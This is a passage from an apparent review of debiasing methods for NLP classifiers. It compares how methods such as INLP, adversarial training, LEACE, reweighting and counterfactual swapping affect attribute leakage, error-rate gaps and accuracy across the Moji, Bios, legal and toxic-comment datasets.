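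The size of this network made little difference. On the undebiased Moji model, eight nonlinear attackers were 87.0% to 87.9% accurate, and a linear one was 84.8% accurate.

The table gives averages over the five runs, in percent. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on Moji and about 54% on Bios.

| Model | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness score | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness score | Bios leakage |
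|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gated model | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Global equal-opportunity loss | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
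| Contrastive, demographic parity | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, equal opportunity | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On Moji, the gated model leaked dialect every time because it receives the dialect as an input. Its fairness score was still 90.1%, within half a point of the best. The gated model was also trained on balanced data, which may account for most of the improvement, so this result doesn't show that using dialect makes a model fairer.

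Only the demographic-parity contrastive model brought leakage close to chance, at 54.2%, but four models that leaked far more had better fairness scores. The 54.2% may also understate leakage, because Shen and colleagues appear to have trained the attackers on Moji's skewed training tweets, where 80% of happy tweets are in AAE. An attacker trained on these tweets can learn to guess dialect from sentiment, which doesn't help on the balanced test tweets.

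INLP raised the fairness score from 61.2% to 85.6% but lowered leakage by only about one point. Shen and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to nonlinear information, which INLP cannot remove. Fairness probably improved so much because they trained each of INLP's 300 classifiers on tweets with a single sentiment. INLP therefore targeted differences between the dialects within each sentiment, which are the differences that affect equal opportunity.

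On Bios, the two contrastive models leaked least, but their fairness scores were about the same as the undebiased model's. The adversarial model, however, had the third-lowest leakage and the highest fairness score.

The contrastive models' poor fairness on Bios may be due more to the dataset's 28 occupation labels than to hiding gender. On smaller versions of Bios, contrastive training had one of the best DTO scores with two occupations and the worst with eight. Choosing settings by DTO, which ignores leakage, also favoured very weak contrastive training on Bios. The weight on the demographic-parity model's contrastive terms was about 1/170 of the weight used on Moji.

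### How strong is the evidence from the correlations?

Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a model's fairness score and how well it hides the attribute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation. It was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. The negative value suggests that models that hid gender better on Bios were slightly less fair.

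The team sorted the models into five groups of similar methods so that each group would count equally. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each method's five runs, then drew 20,000 artificial results from each group, for a total of 100,000 per dataset. All of these results came from 40 trained models, and runs of the same method usually gave similar results, so the sample is closer to eight observations, one per method, than to 100,000.

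Computed from only the eight averages in the table, the correlation is 0.10 on Moji and −0.58 on Bios. Even if these models were a random sample of possible methods, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, from −0.65 to 0.75 on Moji and from −0.91 to 0.21 on Bios. Leaving out the undebiased model changes the Moji correlation to −0.22. The result also depends on which methods the study included, since FairBatch and the equal-opportunity loss are not designed to reduce leakage and the gated model increases it by design.

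The individual cases are stronger evidence than the correlations. The gated model shows that equal treatment doesn't require low leakage, and the contrastive models on Bios show that greatly reducing leakage doesn't necessarily make a model fairer.

### Why leakage and performance gaps can differ

A classifier might not use everything in its representation. Suppose *h* contains one number for sentiment and another for dialect. If the classifier gives the dialect number a weight of zero, its predictions do not depend on that number, but an attacker can still read it perfectly.

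Leakage puts a useful limit on unequal treatment only when the attacker does little better than guessing. If two groups are equally large and the best possible attacker has an accuracy of *A*, the shares of the two groups that a classifier labels happy can differ by at most $2A - 1$. The second-lowest accuracy on Moji, after 54.2%, is 78.8%, which gives a limit of 57.6 percentage points. This is larger than the undebiased model's average TPR gap of 38.8 points, so reducing leakage from 88% to 79% guarantees very little.

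At 54.2%, the limit is 8.4 points, which does restrict the classifier. The contrastive model's fairness score of 88.1% corresponds to an average TPR gap of 11.9 points. If its mistakes followed the stereotype in the training data, it labelled AAE tweets happy too often and SAE tweets sad too often. Someone who saw only its predictions could then guess dialect correctly 54% to 56% of the time, which is about as much leakage as the attacker found.

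Equal opportunity also compares only people with the same task label, whereas the attacker is given texts from all labels together. Even perfect predictions on Bios, with a fairness score of 100%, would reveal some information about gender. Conditional leakage is more closely related to equal opportunity, but Shen and colleagues did not measure it.

### Tests with stronger erasure and fine-tuned encoders

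Stronger erasure with one method reduced the performance gap, but methods that hid the protected attribute better did not always have smaller gaps. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained sentiment classifiers on balanced tweets after erasing dialect with LEOPARD. Keeping fewer dimensions made dialect harder to predict and reduced the TPR gap, from 0.150 without erasure to 0.101 with 75 dimensions, 0.069 with 50 and 0.051 with 15. FaRM and KRaM hid dialect better than LEOPARD did with 15 dimensions, but had larger gaps, of 0.071 and 0.066.

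With 15 dimensions, LEOPARD also lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.6 points, and a classifier that makes more mistakes on everyone can have a smaller gap for that reason alone. When Shao and colleagues removed random directions from their vectors as a control, the TPR gap barely changed, so losing dimensions does not by itself explain the improvement from erasure.

Shen and colleagues kept their encoders frozen and note that fine-tuning might give different results. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on Bios in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They debiased it by changing the training data and used a score based on description length to measure how easily a new classifier could extract gender. A higher score means easier extraction.

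They measured bias as the correlation across occupations between the TPR gap and the share of women. A high value means the model does better on women in occupations with many women and better on men in occupations with many men. Finally, they froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Training data for the encoder | Ease of extracting gender | Bias | Bias with the new layer |
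|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies reduced bias the most, but the encoder still contained almost as much gender information as before, and most of the bias returned with the new layer. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial. Ease of extraction explained only 5% of the variation in the models' total TPR gaps with the original layers, but 45% with the new layers.

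Low leakage did not guarantee fairness here either. Removing gendered words made gender hardest to extract, but bias fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

The relation was much stronger in coreference resolution, which involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. Ease of extraction explained 82% of the variation in total TPR gaps before retraining and 75% afterwards. A model that links *she* to "the secretary" because of a stereotype is using gender directly, which may be why leakage predicts bias better in this task.

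In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found that debiasing could improve a model's output without reducing the gender information in its internal representations. After they trained BERT further with increased dropout, its scores improved slightly on three tests of gender bias, but gender became easier to extract from its last layer (24.63 compared with 23.47, on a similar scale).

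Fine-tuning three encoders without any debiasing to predict occupation on Bios greatly reduced the gender information in them. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the classification layer may cause much of the bias that remains in such models. They did not measure the TPR gaps of the fine-tuned models, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Recent evidence from images and speech

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from the vectors of two chest X-ray encoders. It measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model labels sick patients healthy. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO. Erasure also hid age better in BiomedCLIP, where a nonlinear attacker's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.561, than in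 RAD-DINO, where it fell from 0.853 to 0.692.

Sex showed no such relation. The attacker identified it almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's vectors before and after erasure (AUROC of at least 0.994), but the underdiagnosis gap between men and women was close to zero throughout. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) links how strongly medical-image models encode an attribute to their fairness gaps, but notes that a model does not necessarily use an attribute it encodes.

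Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, directly changed the representations inside speech-recognition models. In one test, they shifted the representations of men's recordings towards the average direction that a classifier associated with women. The share of these recordings that a classifier labelled female at the next layer rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate also rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

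In the most successful test, the error rate for Spanish speakers fell from 11.96% to 11.27%, which closed only a small part of the 8.66-point gap with English speakers. This result shows that a direction that reveals the speaker's group may have little effect on recognition errors. The experiment shifted the attribute instead of erasing it, so it doesn't show what erasure would do.

### Hiding the attribute or equalising error rates

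Whether a model that leaks but has equal error rates is a success depends on the purpose of debiasing.

Hiding the attribute matters most when an organisation shares its vectors. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital shares chest X-ray vectors so others can diagnose collapsed lungs. Another hospital could train an attacker on the vectors of its own patients, whose records it has, and use it to infer which other patients had a chest tube. Equal error rates in diagnosis would not prevent this. Liu and colleagues found a similar risk in the vectors of a language model that summarises hospital records.

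There are also reasons to hide an attribute from the classifier itself. A classifier can't use information it never receives, and hiding the attribute protects against later changes to the system. Orgad and colleagues' experiment shows that a new classification layer can restore bias from a leaky encoder.

However, hiding an attribute is difficult and has limited benefits. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that people with more powerful models than the developer's may recover the attribute. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation designed in advance can guarantee demographic parity on data whose distribution is unknown. A representation that gives parity for one university's applicants may fail to do so at another university or in another year.

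Removing dialect information also does not correct an encoder's errors on that dialect, such as often mistaking happy AAE tweets for sad ones. Simai and colleagues caution that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". It is not a general privacy guarantee either. In Askari and Golnari's experiment, erasing age, sex and race made it no harder to tell whether a patient's X-rays had been in the training data.

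The argument for equal error rates is that wrong decisions harm people, whatever the model's internal vectors contain. Anyone with the predictions, true labels and group labels can measure these errors without guessing which attacker might succeed.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi object that the TPR gap is a poor measure of fairness when the task label and protected attribute are correlated, because debiasing then lowers task accuracy. But a perfect classifier has no TPR gap however strong the correlation is, so this is more an objection to erasing the attribute than to measuring the gap. More serious problems are that equal opportunity takes the true labels as given, and that equal error rates on one task are weak evidence of what happens when someone uses the same representations for another.

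Scoring debiasing with a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each aim. In their 2021 work on contrastive learning, Shen and colleagues used a score that gave accuracy half the weight and leakage and the TPR gap a quarter each. In the 2022 comparison, they chose models by DTO, which gives leakage no weight.

### Objections to using the attribute openly

The gated model uses the protected attribute in every prediction to equalize error rates. It could therefore predict different occupations for a man and a woman with identical biographies. Many people would consider this discrimination even if the error rates for men and women were equal. The model will also use the wrong encoder for anyone whose gender or dialect is recorded incorrectly.

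Bourrel and colleagues' speech method also requires knowing the speaker's group, which is one reason they present it as a diagnostic experiment rather than a practical remedy. They add that moving one group's representations towards another's can imply that the first group should sound like the second.

One defence of gated models is that ignoring group differences can also be unfair to people outside the majority. Averaging over the groups' encoders answers part of the objection to gated models, because identical texts then get identical predictions.

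In Shen and colleagues' comparison, using the protected attribute at prediction time brought little benefit. FairBatch and the global equal-opportunity loss predict without it, and their fairness scores were within two points of the gated model's on Bios and within half a point on Moji. The gated model was one to two points more accurate.

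## Comparisons across tasks and data conditions

On the standard version of Moji, most debiasing methods score almost the same. In Han and colleagues' systematic evaluation of eight methods, seven had a DTO between 26.3 and 27.7, while INLP did worse at 32.3 and the undebiased model had a DTO of 47.9. The methods differed more when the team changed the training data or the task. Studies of legal texts and toxic comments also found that the best method varies by setting.

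### Shifting a dataset towards balance and beyond

Han and colleagues control the training data with a single number, α. If $P(y,z)$ is the original share of each combination of label and group and $Q(y,z)$ is a balanced one, the new share is

$$P'(y,z) = (1-\alpha)\,P(y,z) + \alpha\,Q(y,z)$$

With α = 0 the data keep their original mix, and with α = 1 they are balanced. Above 1, the majority becomes the minority:

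| α | Women among nurses | Women among surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 85% |

This table uses conditional balance. When α is above 1, joint balance can produce negative shares, which the team set to zero before rescaling the others.

On Bios, joint balance gives each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender a share of 1/56, so at α = 2 that rule removes any combination that started with more than 2/56 of the biographies. Professors and physicians of both genders are above that limit. By the formula, the training data then contain neither occupation, although the two make up 40% of the original biographies.

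The eight methods were downsampling, reweighting, a single adversary, diverse adversaries, FairBatch, the per-class and global equal-opportunity losses, and INLP. The team kept the encoders frozen, chose settings by DTO and never changed the test data. Downsampling used conditional balance and reweighting used joint balance, and this difference affected the results.

### Unequal classes in Moji

The team first kept happy and sad tweets equally common and varied the share of happy tweets written in AAE from 20% to 80%. Accuracy and fairness changed greatly for the undebiased model and noticeably for INLP, but stayed about the same for the other seven methods.

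When the classes were unequal, reweighting and the global equal-opportunity loss had the best accuracy and DTO. This held both when Han and colleagues made 90% of the tweets happy and varied the stereotyping, and when they fixed the stereotyping and varied the share of happy tweets. They attribute the result to these two methods correcting for unequal classes as well as for stereotyping.

Downsampling preserves the ratio between the classes, so if 90% of the training tweets are happy, 90% are still happy afterwards. A model trained on them learns to favour "happy" and makes many mistakes on the test set, where half of the tweets are sad. Downsampling lost accuracy, although it remained fair. Part of the advantage of reweighting and the global loss therefore comes from the balanced test set. If 90% of the tweets in actual use were happy, favouring "happy" would reduce accuracy much less.

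According to Han and colleagues, adversaries and INLP have worse DTO on Moji because they hide dialect without considering sentiment. This explanation fits the results with unequal classes better than those on the standard mix, where diverse adversaries had the lowest DTO. They also point out that an adversary trained on few examples of a group recognises that group poorly, which limits what the encoder learns to hide.

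*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021), an earlier experiment on tweets, got a different result for adversaries. Its adversarially trained model kept a high F-score but became less fair as stereotyping increased, while INLP stayed fair but its F-score fell. Han and colleagues chose their models by DTO, which rules out models that are accurate but very unfair, and this may be why their adversaries did better. The 2021 paper also tested a loss that gives rare classes more weight. When 70% to 90% of tweets were positive, this loss gave the highest F-score but poor fairness, so correcting for unequal classes was not enough on its own to make the model fair.

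The undebiased model was fairer when 40% of the happy tweets were in AAE than when 50% were, so balancing the training data did not make it as fair as possible. The slight skew apparently offset some other source of bias, perhaps in the frozen encoder.

### Twenty-eight occupations

Han and colleagues got a different ranking on Bios. When they varied only the stereotyping, the two adversarial methods did best on fairness. An adversary does not use the occupation label, so having 28 occupations does not make adversarial training harder. On Moji, not using the task label had been a weakness.

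The equal-opportunity losses are harder to train with because they adjust their weights for every occupation. The global version was less fair than the per-class version because it is also designed to equalise results between occupations, which this test did not require. Downsampling had the lowest accuracy because it discarded so many biographies.

Under joint balance, fairness improved as α rose from 0 to 1, but accuracy did not, because the test biographies kept their natural mix of occupations, in which three in ten are of professors. Accuracy fell sharply as α rose above 1. At α = 2, the training data contains no professors or physicians, so a model can label at most about 60% of the test biographies correctly. The global loss did best when both the occupations and the genders were unbalanced, as it had on Moji.

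### Predicting a score instead of a class

For their third task, Han and colleagues predicted the valence of 2,883 Facebook posts, or how positive each one is, on a scale from 1 to 9. They measured performance by the correlation between the predictions and the annotators' ratings. They measured fairness as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the correlations for men's and women's posts. For methods that require classes, they grouped similar scores into one class.

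| Method | Correlation (%) | Fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 85.2 | 39.50 |
| Reweighting | 63.7 | 84.7 | 39.39 |
| Global equal-opportunity loss | 65.4 | 85.0 | 37.73 |
| Per-class equal-opportunity loss | 65.9 | 85.1 | 37.25 |
| FairBatch | 68.3 | 85.2 | 35.04 |
| Diverse adversaries | 69.0 | 85.7 | 34.14 |
| Single adversary | 69.4 | 85.8 | 33.72 |
| INLP | 70.5 | 88.5 | 31.68 |

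INLP, the weakest method on Moji, was the best on this small dataset. Han and colleagues suggest that a simple linear method suits a dataset of this size, while the deeper methods overfit it. They conclude that debiasing can substantially improve fairness in this kind of task, but in the table only INLP improves it by more than a point. The other methods lowered DTO almost entirely by predicting better.

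The result also depends on the fairness measure. The team repeated the experiment using the posts' ratings for arousal (emotional intensity). INLP's correlations for men and women differed by 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the undebiased model, though both figures varied a lot between runs. But INLP had the smallest difference in average error between men and women, 0.03 points on the rating scale against 0.08.

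### When a group is missing

Downsampling failed on arousal, where its predictions had zero correlation with the true ratings. If one group has no texts with a certain label, balancing the groups means discarding the other group's texts with that label, and preserving the ratio between labels then means discarding all the remaining texts. FairBatch stopped with an error on the most heavily altered versions of Bios when a batch contained nobody from the smallest group.

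Protecting several attributes at once makes such gaps more likely. Two genders, two dialects and three age bands make 12 groups, and crossing these with 28 occupations would give 336 cells. Han and colleagues therefore caution against resampling and reweighting when there are many groups.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, removed groups on purpose. They took biographies from five medical occupations and kept only female nurses and psychologists and only male surgeons, dentists and physicians for training. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa with several methods:

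- Neutralising replaces gendered pronouns, titles and names with neutral ones, in both training and test texts.
- Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher loss.
- Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores, which indicate overconfidence.
- Debiased focal loss reduces the influence of texts that a second classifier expects the model to get right.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, and the gaps are differences between men and women in average F1.

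| Method | Male nurses, altered data | Female surgeons, altered data | Gap, altered data | Gap, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 14.8 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Neutralising | 61.5 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Group DRO | 0.0 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.0 | 38.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Debiased focal loss | 0.0 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Neutralising was the only method that identified any male nurses. The training data contained none, so weighting schemes had no such examples to strengthen, and the models had learned that *she* indicates a nurse. Spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss had small gaps between genders mainly because they did badly on both, with average F1 scores of around 50% or less.

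On the original biographies, neutralising had the widest gap. The test set had only 1,000 biographies, with perhaps 20 male nurses, so gaps of a few points are not reliable. Still, these results give no evidence that the best method for extreme stereotyping is also the best for ordinary data. Neutralising hid gender far better than the other methods, with attackers 65.4% accurate compared with at least 93% for the others, so lower leakage again did not bring a smaller gap.

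### Legal texts in five languages

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested debiasing on court cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. The texts are in English, German, French, Italian and Chinese. The models predicted, for example, which human rights a state had violated or how severe a crime was. The study compared groups by ten attributes, some of which, such as the area of law, are not personal characteristics.

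The comparison included two methods beyond those already described. IRM discourages features whose best use differs between groups, and V-REx penalises variation in the groups' losses. The table shows the F1 score of the worst-served group for five of the attributes:

| Method | Defendant state's region (Europe) | Political direction of ruling (US) | Language (Switzerland) | Area of law (Switzerland) | Defendant's gender (China) |
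|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9 | 76.6 | 65.0 | **56.9** | **60.1** |
| Equal sampling of groups | 48.9 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Adversary | 47.9 | 40.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO | **49.8** | 75.4 | **69.9** | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| IRM | 48.1 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| V-REx | 48.3 | **77.1** | 62.4 | 56.0 | 58.3 |

Ordinary training and Group DRO each did best for the worst-served group on four of the ten attributes, and V-REx did best on two. The adversary did worse than ordinary training on nine of the ten. On the political direction of US rulings, the adversary had the smallest disparity between groups, but only because its average score had fallen from 78.1 to 41.0.

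Chalkidis and colleagues argue that these methods work in controlled experiments but fail on realistic data, where groups and labels are unbalanced and their shares change over time. They trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. Their analysis only partly supports this argument, since the groups whose labels had changed most did not generally have the lowest scores.

The smallest group did worst for only four of the ten attributes. Public law, the largest area in the Swiss data, had an F1 score of 56.9 with ordinary training, against 83.4 for penal law. Chalkidis and colleagues cite the possible explanation that Swiss penal rulings are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Adding more public-law cases would not remove that difference.

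Brandl and colleagues used a selection of the same European cases, divided by whether the defendant state was in Eastern Europe. Spectral decoupling raised the F1 score from 83.1 to 84.2 for Eastern European states and from 83.3 to 87.1 for the others. Both groups gained, but the gap widened from 0.2 to 2.9 points. Whether a developer would call this an improvement depends on whether they judge by the worst-served group's score or by the gap.

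### Smaller gaps through worse results

A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at classifying the better-served group. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) checked for this on Bios with four techniques: enforcing equal opportunity, training a separate classifier for each gender (decoupled classifiers), adding copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped (counterfactual data augmentation), and INLP.

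| Technique | Accuracy | TPR gap | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Occupations whose gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89% | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% | |
| Equal opportunity | 72.81% | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% | 39% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87% | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% | 39% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 79.79% | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% | 39% |
| INLP | 78.14% | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% | 14% |

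Every technique lowered the true positive rate for both women and men. The drops were at most 0.2 points for decoupled classifiers and counterfactual augmentation, which is too small to count as harm. The equal-opportunity method lowered each gender's rate by about seven points, and INLP lowered it by nearly two.

The effects of debiasing varied by occupation. The equal-opportunity method reduced the gap in recognition rates between male and female surgeons from 26.2 to 3.3 points, but almost entirely because the model recognised fewer men. The rate for men fell from 62% to 40%, while the rate for women stayed at about 37%. The same method widened the gap among psychologists from 3.0 to 25.3 points. Counterfactual augmentation worked much better for rappers, raising the rate for women from 68% to 83% while the rate for men stayed at 84%.

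Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should "do no harm", meaning that it should narrow the gap without lowering the score of the group that was worse off before, such as women among surgeons or men among nurses. No technique met this standard in more than half of the occupations. Decoupled classifiers came closest overall but hardly changed the model, so Zhu and colleagues present the standard as a minimum requirement, not a measure of success.

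### Toxic comments

Models that detect toxic comments can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to compare remedies for three possible sources of this bias. They used about 400,000 comments that mention a gender, race or religion.

*Upstream bias* comes from the language model's original training, and the team tried to remove it with SentDebias, a linear erasure method. *Sample bias* arises when comments about one group are more often toxic, so the team added artificial toxic comments until the groups had similar rates of toxicity. *Over-amplification bias* arises when one group appears in more comments, and therefore more contexts, than another. To correct this, the team swapped identity words so that each comment appeared once for every group.

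Swapping worked best. By the team's count, it improved all three fairness measures in seven of nine combinations of model and attribute, while adding toxic comments did so in two. For religion, RoBERTa's gap in true positive rates fell from 0.160 to 0.003, and its AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.873. Race was the exception, with the same gap widening from 0.002 to 0.019 for BERT and from 0.011 to 0.038 for RoBERTa.

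Removing upstream bias before fine-tuning mostly did not help. Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning often shrank the gaps, but it also lowered AUROC to around 0.5, the score for random guessing. The erased directions evidently contained most of what the models had learned about toxicity.

However, the comparison favours swapping because Elsafoury and colleagues made their test set by the same kind of word replacement. Changing only the test set had large effects. BERT's gender gap fell from 0.111 on the original comments to 0.036 on the swapped ones, while RoBERTa's religion gap rose from 0.030 to 0.160.

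Later work on hate speech supports swapping. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that swapping reduced unfairness towards individuals for every attribute, dataset and model tested. The other methods gave mixed results. On one dataset, for example, causal debiasing reduced religious bias in every model but did not reduce gender bias in any of them.

However, swapping can fail when the training data contain few gendered sentences, according to *FairLangProc* (2025), which applied many debiasing methods to BERT on nine language tasks. The technique would also be hard to apply to Moji, because dialect has no simple list of opposites. Similarly, Brandl and colleagues could not neutralise the European court cases because places and organisations throughout the text reveal the defendant state.

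### Newer tasks, languages and models

Methods still rank differently from task to task in recent comparisons. *UNMASK* (2026) covers toxic comments and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In inference, the unwanted shortcuts are features such as word patterns, not personal characteristics. The method that did best on inference raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a test in which such shortcuts fail. On toxic comments, the same method did worse than DFR, a method that can retrain only the final layer, for the worst-served group.

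DFR did no better than ordinary training on natural language inference, where the shortcuts involve sentence patterns spread across three labels. Retraining only the final layer, as DFR does, could not correct for them. LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference examples by about 15 points. Gains also depended on the model. The method that gained 12.6 points with BERT gained only 4.1 with RoBERTa, which had relied less on the shortcuts to begin with.

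*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) varies the language of the biographies. Erasure worked better when computed from several languages than from one, even for a language that was not among them. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 to name the occupation in Bios. Self-debiasing raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.5% and lowered the TPR gap from 28.5 to 25.9 points. Prefix prompting also raised accuracy slightly, but widened the gap to 28.9 points.

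### How the test data can reverse the result

Debiasing lowered accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but all eight methods raised it on Han and colleagues' standard version of Moji. *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* (Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of test data can produce this disagreement. Each model was evaluated on two test sets, one balanced and the other with the same stereotyping as the training data.

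On the skewed Moji test set, fairer models were less accurate. On the balanced test set, the plotted debiased models were both fairer and more accurate than the undebiased model. Dialect is a useful clue to sentiment in the skewed tweets but a misleading one in the balanced tweets.

Kuzmin and colleagues' 2024 work on selective debiasing shows the size of the effect. It also compares LEACE and selective LEACE with methods that retrain the model. In this work, LEACE is applied to the input of every layer of the classifier, and selective LEACE keeps the original prediction unless the edit changes it a lot.

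| Method | Moji accuracy, skewed test | Moji accuracy, balanced test | Moji DTO, skewed | Moji DTO, balanced | Two-occupation Bios DTO, skewed | Two-occupation Bios DTO, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 71.9% | 43.6 | 41.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| Single adversary | 72.0% | 74.0% | 38.4 | 30.7 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | 72.4% | 74.1% | 38.3 | 30.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Equal-opportunity balancing | 73.6% | 74.8% | 36.2 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
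| Joint balancing | 73.2% | 74.5% | 36.7 | 29.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| LEACE on every text | 66.8% | 73.0% | 41.4 | 35.2 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Selective LEACE | 71.8% | 73.7% | 36.2 | 29.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |

The single adversary lowered accuracy by seven points on the skewed Moji test and raised it by two on the balanced one. On Moji, selective LEACE did as well as the best retraining methods. On the two-occupation version of Bios, it did worse than all of them but much better than applying LEACE to every text. Selective LEACE is therefore a reasonable choice when retraining is impractical.

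Results on the skewed test set estimate how well a model will perform if future texts resemble the training data, while results on the balanced set show how it performs where the stereotype no longer holds. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend reporting both.

### Models that may abstain

A model can pass its least certain predictions to a person. Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) tested whether debiased models' uncertainty estimates still indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong. They ranked each model's predictions by uncertainty and measured the remaining errors as they removed the most uncertain predictions.

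On a skewed test set of nine occupations from Bios, balancing for equal opportunity lowered accuracy by only 0.9% in relative terms but raised this error measure by more than 25%. With the per-class equal-opportunity loss, accuracy fell by 1.5% and the error measure rose by 34%. Checking only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. Joint reweighting did not raise the error measure on these biographies and had the best trade-off with fairness on both datasets.

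Letting models abstain on their most uncertain predictions also changed which method was fairest. The researchers replaced those predictions with the correct labels, which assumes a human reviewer who never makes mistakes. On the balanced Bios test set, the per-class loss was at first about as fair as the other methods. Once 15% of predictions were replaced, it was much less fair than they were, and less fair even than the undebiased model. Joint reweighting was at first slightly less fair than the other debiasing methods, but became fairer than them after 20%.

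Confidence scores from debiased models were also worse for detecting texts unlike the training data. On Moji, detection fell by around 15 points with INLP and FairBatch. When detection instead relied on how unusual a text's representation was, most of the loss disappeared, and with joint reweighting there was no loss on either dataset.

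## What the surveys say and why they disagree

The ranking of debiasing methods can change with the task, dataset and model, and no single experiment covers them all, so developers often turn to surveys. In an empirical survey, researchers run several techniques themselves under the same conditions. They can then rank the techniques, but only for the models, settings and measures they included. In a literature review, researchers summarise other people's papers. A review can cover hundreds of techniques and show how a field tests them, but it can't rank them if the papers used different data and measures.

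### An empirical survey of five techniques

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tried to reduce gender, racial and religious bias in four pretrained language models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared five techniques:

- Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on Wikipedia text in which words such as *he* and *she*, or *church* and *mosque*, have been swapped.
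- Dropout also trains the model further, while switching off more of its internal units at random than usual. This may disrupt unwanted associations between words.
- INLP, when used against gender bias, erases what distinguishes sentences with male words, female words or neither.
- SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in such words, finds the main directions in which their vectors vary, and removes those directions.
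- Self-Debias first gives the model a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender", to find out which words this makes more likely. It then makes those words less likely in the real output.

They scored the models on three benchmarks. One, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), measures whether a model's vectors associate one group with one kind of concept. SEAT places each word in a simple sentence, such as "this is a" followed by the word, and compares the sentences' vectors. Each concept word's score is its average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. If the scores average 0.10 for career words and −0.08 for family words, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across both sets of words, the effect size is (0.10 + 0.08) / 0.12 = 1.5. An effect size of zero would mean no association.

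StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test which sentences a model assigns higher probability to. One StereoSet example begins "our housekeeper is" and offers the endings *Mexican*, *American* and *computer*. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers the stereotypical ending to the anti-stereotypical one. The unrelated ending, *computer*, is there to check whether the model still prefers meaningful sentences. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of almost identical sentences, such as one calling people who live in trailers alcoholics and one saying the same of people who live in mansions. The ideal stereotype score on both benchmarks is 50%.

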